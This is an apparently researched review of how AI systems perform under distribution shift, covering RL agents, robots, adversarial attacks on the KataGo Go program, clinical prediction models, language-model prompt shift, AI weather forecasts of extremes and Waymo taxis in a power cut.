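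Reasoning did not always help in the training environment. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second starting model, which had briefly practiced web shopping. Turning reasoning off raised that model's success on household tasks, the training environment, from 73.0% to 77.0%, but lowered its success at web shopping from 15.2% to 0.8%. A developer who looked only at household tasks would have chosen the agent that transferred worse. The researchers suggest that agents without reasoning learn patterns specific to one environment.

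This advantage of reasoning has exceptions. Agents trained on web shopping did better at Sokoban without reasoning, by 5.0 points with one starting model and 3.5 with the other. Because the agents differed in both training and testing, the comparison can't separate the effect of training with reasoning from the effect of using it in the test. The individual success rates are better evidence than the paper's summary figures, which can't be right because they include relative drops of more than 200%, and a success rate can't fall by more than 100%.

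Adding irrelevant details to the training environment, such as a remark that a wall is blue, reduced some of the losses in performance. For agents trained on web shopping, it raised success on household tasks from 17.0% to 25.8%, compared with 21.9% before RL. In other cases the effect was small or negative.

Imitation training before RL helped agents keep their skills in the environments it covered, much as data coverage did in the controlled training experiments. The imitation data included web shopping but not Sokoban. RL on Sokoban reduced success at web shopping by 56% in the agent without imitation training and by only 11% in the agent with it. But after RL on web shopping, the imitation-trained agent's success at Sokoban fell by 36%, while the other agent's rose slightly.

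### A method of reasoning that gives way on harder problems

Writing out reasoning helps only if the reasoning is good. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) examined how a model's method changes under distribution shift. They gave the language model Qwen2.5-7B the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and asked it to find several inputs that produce a given output.

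One of the functions adds the first and last digits of the input and replaces the first digit with the remainder after dividing that sum by 5. It also replaces each middle digit with its remainder after division by 5, and drops the last digit. To get the output 424331344, a solver can copy its last eight digits into the middle of the input and pick first and last digits whose sum leaves a remainder of 4. Three inputs that work are 4243313440, 3243313441 and 2243313442. Guessing whole strings is impractical because only about one in two million ten-digit strings works.

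After RL on 18 functions, the model reached about 90% accuracy on six new ones, and it derived its answers in 85% of cases. It could therefore handle new functions when nothing else changed. Pang and Wang then tested it on tasks that required more answers, longer outputs, or both, and on functions that change the length of the string.

Accuracy stayed above 80% when the model had to give more answers. Under the other three changes, the model derived its answers less than half the time and otherwise guessed complete strings and checked them, often until it reached its response length limit. Accuracy fell to 6% on functions that change the string's length, although these problems had the same format as the training problems.

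The change that helped was to make half the training problems reversible, so that each output has exactly one possible input. One such function reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit. These problems look less like the test, which asks for several answers, but they make guessing almost useless. A guess at a six-digit input has one chance in a million, so nearly all the rewards go to attempts that derive the answer. Averaged over three training runs, the results on functions that change the string's length were:

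| Training problems | Answers reached by derivation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Several possible inputs | 48.3% | 5.3% |
| Half with several inputs, half with one | 93.3% | 21.7% |

Adding more functions with several possible inputs did not have this effect, so greater variety doesn't explain it. Making three-quarters of the problems reversible increased derivation further but lowered accuracy. That model made more calculation errors and sometimes gave too few answers.

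Pang and Wang's figures suggest that the change of method explains only part of the failure, although they treat it as the main cause. Even if the first model derived all of its correct answers, only about 11% of its derived answers were right. The second model almost always used the better method and still failed on most problems.

The choice of model also limits what the result shows. Pang and Wang wanted a model that could learn the task but could still fail. They rejected Llama 3.1 8B because it reached only 27.1% on the easiest test after RL, and Qwen3-4B because it reached 97.8% after 20 training steps. The result, like those of other diagnostic tests, therefore doesn't show how often stronger models fail in this way.

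### Robots with new tasks and new objects

*R³* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared RL with imitation in a simulated robot that arranges blocks on a table. A model with 4 billion parameters looks at the scene and writes a short instruction, such as "push the blue cube to the green star", and a separate controller, which stays the same throughout, moves the arm. The imitation model learned to reproduce an expert's instructions without reasoning. The R³ model was first trained on examples of the expert's reasoning, then rewarded through RL when its own reasoning led to instructions that matched the expert's.

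The table shows success on five tasks that none of the models trained on. The averages are calculated from the published figures.

| Held-out task | Untrained model | Imitation | RL only | R³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal line | 34.6% | 16.7% | 26.3% | 30.9% |
| Rectangle | 1.8% | 2.1% | 12.0% | 6.0% |
| "mid" | 49.3% | 42.3% | 53.9% | 51.0% |
| "iL", related to a trained L shape | 25.6% | 27.3% | 29.2% | 37.2% |
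| Clearing half the table | 27.3% | 69.7% | 59.0% | 74.5% |
| Average | 27.7% | 31.6% | 36.1% | 39.9% |

R³ beat imitation on all five new tasks, while the two were often about equal on the nine training tasks. But R³ also had the expert's reasoning to learn from. The "RL only" model did not, and it still beat imitation on four of the five new tasks, though its lead on one of those four was smaller than the margin of error.

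Part of the advantage came from reasoning during the test. When Wu and colleagues made the trained R³ model answer without reasoning, its average fell to 35.6%, and it lost about half of its lead over imitation. This comparison used the same trained model with and without reasoning, unlike the one on household tasks.

Training also made performance worse in some cases. The untrained model was better than R³ at diagonal lines, and on "mid" it scored 56.3% without reasoning, more than any trained model. Wu and colleagues found that the expert preferred a different type of instruction for diagonal lines, so learning from it moved the models away from an approach that worked better.

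Results from physical robots are similar but harder to interpret. In *LaST-R1*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a few demonstrations followed by RL to train a model to control robot arms on four tasks, including opening a zipped bag and wiping a vase. They compared it with π0.5, a robot model that learned from 100 demonstrations per task. With unfamiliar objects, average success fell from 71% to 40% for π0.5 and from 94% to 82.5% for the RL-trained model.

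The two systems also differ in design and earlier training, so the difference in their scores can't be attributed to RL alone. Each score comes from only 20 attempts, so a single attempt changes it by five points. Chen and colleagues made a closer comparison in simulation, training models on nine tasks from a group of ten and testing them on the tenth. Ordinary RL, which adjusts only the robot's actions, brought little improvement on the held-out tasks and made performance worse in two of the four groups. Models trained with their own method, which also trains internal vectors that the model computes before it acts, kept improving on the held-out tasks.

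### Go programs and opponents that search for weaknesses

In all these tests, the researchers chose the new conditions without looking for those in which a particular agent would do worst, but an opponent has good reason to look for them. KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used RL to train another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it loses to amateurs.

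The attacker's best-known method is to get the Go program KataGo to form a ring of connected stones around some of the attacker's stones, and then to surround the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. KataGo still plays to win, so this is a loss of competence, not goal misgeneralization.

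The 97% measures something different from the success rates of the shopping agents and robots. If situation x arises with frequency q(x) and the agent fails in it with probability e(x), a test on ordinary new conditions estimates the average failure rate, the sum of q(x) · e(x). An opponent looks for the x with the largest e(x) among the situations it can bring about, however rare they normally are.

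If KataGo lost one ordinary game in 10,000 to such a ring, nobody would notice. But an opponent that can force the ring in nearly every game can use the same weakness to win nearly every game. The attack therefore doesn't show that KataGo usually plays badly in unusual positions. Similarly, a robot's good average on new tasks doesn't show that it would cope with someone trying to make it fail.

KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training to make it more resistant. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defenses. The first trained the program on hand-built examples of the attack. The second alternated between training new attackers and training the program against them. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the architecture caused the weakness.

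Some of these defenses stopped the known attacks, but none withstood new attackers trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again variations on the ring. The programs had learned to handle particular examples of the trick but not the trick in general. Tseng and colleagues consider Go a favorable case for robustness, because the programs are strong on average and the game is narrow and adversarial by nature.

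## Deployed systems and rare events

Ordinary use can expose a deployed system's weaknesses even without an adversary, because it eventually brings conditions that the developers never sampled. Records of such use are realistic but hard to interpret. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders often can't tell what was new to the system. Spectacular failures get more attention than months of uneventful service, and operators may not disclose smaller failures. There is also rarely a control, such as the same system working in the same place without the change. Weather forecasting is a partial exception, because much of its training data is public and researchers can retrain some of the models.

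### A sepsis model at new hospitals

Sepsis is organ damage caused by an extreme reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital records software, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared its scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. According to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alarms were correct.

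The change of hospital doesn't account for all of this gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. The two AUCs therefore partly measure different things. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in other external tests of the model, so no single score was a good guide to its performance at another hospital.

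Epic's 2022 sepsis model combines many decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it before use.

| Health system | AUC | Score at which alerts catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Median stay |
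|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 0.9 days |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 1.25 days |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 0.2 days |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 0.2 days |

This time the external results were close to or better than those from Epic's own tests, which had ranged from 0.83 to 0.86. The new model did better than the original at all four systems, where the original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Local tuning may not explain the whole improvement, because Epic also changed the type of model and corrected earlier problems. One suspected problem was that the original model used antibiotic orders as a cue. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so this cue can raise the score without giving an early warning. Neither model had broad pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show whether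 pretraining helps.

Even after tuning, the same score meant different things at different hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The differences in AUC are harder to interpret, because a different mix of patients can raise the AUC even if the model handles each kind of patient equally well at every hospital. At Emory and MetroHealth, half of the visits lasted about five hours or less, and many of those patients were probably easy to tell from patients with sepsis. The results also leave out 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, because those patients met the criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet.

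### Hospital marks in medical images

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley et al., 2018) traced a similar gap to a shortcut. The network was trained on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, about 34% of which showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. Recognizing an image's source could therefore help the network predict pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.93 on held-out images from these two sources but 0.82 on images from Indiana.

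X-ray images carry traces of their origin, such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. A network could identify the source of more than 99.9% of the images. Because pneumonia rates differed so much between sources, ranking the images by source alone gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested whether the network was relying on source by resampling the training data. When both sources had the same rate of pneumonia, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on those from familiar sources. When the rates differed tenfold, its score rose on the familiar sources but not in Indiana.

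DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in X-rays relied partly on text markers and the patient's position. In common training sets, images with and without the disease came from different collections. The networks did much worse on images from other hospitals.

Pretraining on many medical images does not necessarily remove such cues. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen examined ten models pretrained on large collections of tissue images. Staining and other local procedures make slides from different hospitals look different, as in Camelyon17, and all ten models' vectors strongly encoded which hospital a slide came from. Only one model encoded the biology more strongly than the hospital, and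 the difference was slight. When classifiers built on these vectors made mistakes, they tended to confuse a sample with other cancers from the same hospital. The study tested the models' vectors rather than their clinical use, so it doesn't show how often patients would get a wrong result.

### Language models and other people's prompts

The people who use a language model may write differently from those whose prompts its developers used for fine-tuning. Seegmiller and Preum (2026, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*) measured the effect of this difference using WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They divided about 479,000 English prompts and their first replies by date, region and type of user (how early people joined and how often they wrote). They then made 192 pairings of training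 and test sets from these groups.

For a test on prompts from California, for example, their method, called LENS, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on prompts and replies from another region, such as Tokyo.
2. Fine-tune a second copy of the same pretrained model on prompts and replies from California. The researchers call this copy the oracle.
3. Give both models 100 other prompts from California and have GPT-4o judge which answer is better or whether they tie.

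Seegmiller and Preum did this with three pretrained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, producing 81 fine-tuned models. They also used MAUVE to measure how much the two sets of prompts overlap. MAUVE scores are close to 1 for very similar collections of text and close to 0 for very different ones. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96.

| What differs between training and test prompts | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Won | Tied |
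|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The mismatched models lost 73% of all comparisons on average. A slightly worse answer and a useless one both count as losses, so this figure doesn't measure how far their accuracy fell. Two equally good models that tied 16% of the time would each lose 42%, so the 44% loss rate for time is a small effect.

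The design also makes the effect of time look smaller than the effects of region and type of user. The oracle for a given month trained on prompts from all months through that one, so some of its data came from the same months as the other model's. If the other model trained on the first three months and the oracle on the first six, about half of the oracle's data came from the shared months. The models compared by region and type of user trained on separate groups.

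Within one kind of change, models generally lost more often when the training and test prompts overlapped less, as measured by MAUVE. As the delay between training and test prompts grew, MAUVE fell and losses rose. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar, with a MAUVE of 0.54, and the model trained on Tokyo prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on Californian prompts, compared with the usual 88%. But MAUVE can't predict losses across different kinds of change. Prompts from different types of user overlapped slightly more than prompts from different periods, yet the models lost about twice as often. A company therefore couldn't use a single MAUVE threshold to warn of losses from every kind of change.

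Some of the oracle's advantage may come from training on near copies of the test prompts. Frequent users often reused a template with small changes, such as asking for a very short reply to a different message each time. The researchers kept the test prompts out of the oracle's training data, but other versions of the same templates may have remained.

The 14-billion-parameter model lost about as often as the 7-billion-parameter one, and slightly more often across types of user (89% against 88%). This is weak evidence against a benefit from scale, because the larger model was compared with an equally large oracle, and both could have answered better than the smaller models without changing the loss rate. The result does show that fine-tuning on matching prompts gave the larger model as much of an advantage over its mismatched copy as it gave the smaller one.

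### A weather model trained without strong cyclones

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They predict the atmosphere's state a few hours ahead and repeat this step to forecast several days ahead. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a model can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data.

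Researchers trained several versions of the AI weather model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, leaving different storms out of each, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones, the strongest kind, from 2018 to 2023. A cyclone is stronger when the air pressure at its center is lower. In the ERA5 weather dataset, Category 5 corresponds roughly to a central pressure below 970 hectopascals (hPa), and Category 3 to one below 988 hPa.

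| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, none of it with strong cyclones | About the same |
| Category 3–5 cyclones everywhere | Much too weak, with pressure barely below 980 hPa |
| Category 3–5 cyclones in the Western Pacific only | Pressure well below 970 hPa for many cyclones there |
| Category 3–5 cyclones in the North Atlantic only | Pressure well below 970 hPa for many cyclones there |

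In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds sped up by 140 kilometers per hour in a single day. FourCastNet, trained on data without strong cyclones, predicted that Lee would weaken at first and then reach only moderate strength. When a forecast started from a cyclone already stronger than any in training, the model predicted that the cyclone would weaken. These errors are dangerous because the forecast contains no warning of the coming storm.

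The experiment has controls that field records usually lack. Removing a random quarter of the data did little harm, so the failure didn't come from having less data. The researchers trained each version five times from different starting values, so an unlucky run probably doesn't explain the failure. All versions had similar accuracy on ordinary global weather, and the version trained without strong cyclones predicted their paths about as well as the version trained on all the data. A standard test score would therefore not have revealed the problem.

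The training data still contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help. Such storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing moisture, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Strong cyclones from another ocean did help, because they work in the same way, but the transfer was partial. When trained without strong cyclones from the Western Pacific, FourCastNet matched the version trained on the full dataset on only 3 of the 13 cyclones there.

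### Why some models forecast Dubai's record rain

In April 2024, Dubai and its surroundings had 60 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast and AIFS, two widely used AI weather models, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, even though the most in their training data for that area was 33 mm (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*).

The models could have extrapolated from weaker rain in Dubai, or they could have learned from heavier rain elsewhere, which the researchers call translocation. The training data contained many similar storms between 20 and 50 degrees north with at least as much rain. To find out which it was, the researchers capped the rainfall of those storms at 30 mm per 12 hours, left Dubai's data unchanged and fine-tuned GraphCast on the result. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to just over 30 mm. It still predicted the winds and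 pressure correctly, and its accuracy on global weather hardly changed.

This is good evidence that GraphCast uses what it learns in one region to forecast another. The result is harder to interpret than that of the cyclone experiment, in which the models never trained on the missing storms. Fine-tuning on capped storms teaches GraphCast that such storms bring at most 30 mm, so it may have unlearned higher totals that it could otherwise have inferred. Full retraining would avoid this problem, but the researchers considered it too expensive.

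GraphCast also did badly on some storms within its training range. The researchers picked the five heaviest rainfalls of this type from 2020 to 2023, each with at least 90 mm in 12 hours. The training data included a similar storm with 126 mm, yet GraphCast's five-day forecasts for the five storms peaked between 30 and 60 mm. This may be because such storms are rare, or because neural networks learn large patterns more easily than small ones and tend to smooth out sharp peaks. FuXi, a third model, smooths more as it forecasts further ahead. It predicted about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead, so its low five-day forecast was largely due to smoothing rather than the storm's rarity.

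### Record heat, cold and wind

Case studies can't show how often AI forecasts fail in unprecedented weather. For *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) therefore collected every value in 2018 and 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for its location and calendar month. For 2020 alone, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Neighboring locations often broke records in the same heat wave, so the number of independent events is much smaller.

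In a comparison of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, the AI models were usually more accurate on ordinary weather. But HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length, with the largest advantage in short forecasts.

The AI models mostly predicted hot records as too cool, cold records as too warm and record winds as too weak, and they predicted too few records overall. The error grew almost in proportion to how far the weather broke the record, as if each forecast had a soft limit near the old record. With a hard limit at the old record, a day 4 degrees hotter than that record would produce an error of at least 4 degrees. HRES calculates the weather from physical equations, which have no such limit.

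Judging forecasts only on days when a record occurred can favor a model that predicts extremes too often, so Zhang and colleagues also judged them on days when a model predicted a record. HRES still did better than the AI models. Those models' errors may not all come from failed extrapolation, though, because they were trained to minimize their average error, which encourages forecasts close to the average of the possible outcomes.

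These results also limit how much we can expect AI models to learn from other regions. A record temperature in Siberia would be ordinary in many warmer places, so the training data contained plenty of days just as hot. The models still underestimated heat records in every climate zone with enough data. As in the cyclone experiment, training examples with the same values don't seem to be enough if they come from different weather.

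### Better cyclone paths, but winds that are too weak

Newer AI weather models produce many possible forecasts instead of a single average one. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares such models with IFS-ENS, the European Centre's physics-based set of forecasts. For about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, the AI model FGN gave a higher probability than IFS-ENS to the places where the cyclone went. This comparison excludes twelve other cyclones because too few of the forecasts contained a cyclone that matched the real one.

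FGN still underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based forecasts were within 10% of the reference on average. Some of this error may come from FGN's ERA5 training data, which underestimate cyclone winds. FGN's cyclones were close in strength to those in ERA5 even after fine-tuning on data with stronger winds. An AI model trained on such data can therefore underestimate a cyclone even when it is no stronger than earlier ones.

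*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* suggests that this weakness is avoidable. It describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model also trained on a database of historical cyclones. For cyclones from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were about as accurate as forecasts leading operational models made at least a day later. This result is an average over many cyclones, so it doesn't show that the model could forecast one stronger than any in its training data.

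An AI model can forecast cyclone paths well on average but forecast unusual paths poorly. Large-scale winds mostly determine where a cyclone goes, and these winds usually have precedents, which helps explain why AI models predict paths better than strength. But according to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), Pangu-Weather did worse than physics-based models on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023, even though it predicted paths better overall from 2020 to 2024.

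### Driverless taxis in a power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo (2025) gave its own account in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that some had to wait for an answer, which added to the congestion.

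Waymo had prepared its cars for dead traffic lights, but its procedure for cars to request confirmation from staff dated from when its fleet was smaller. Suppose 500 cars each reach a dead light every five minutes and request confirmation at one in twenty. Staff then get five requests a minute, and if they can answer only four, the queue grows by 60 requests an hour. A test of one car at one dead light would not reveal this problem, because the service can fail even when each car is as competent as usual.

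The figure of 7,000 comes from Waymo and counts only successful crossings, so it doesn't give a failure rate. The company's training data are not public, and outsiders can't tell how many examples of dead traffic lights they included.
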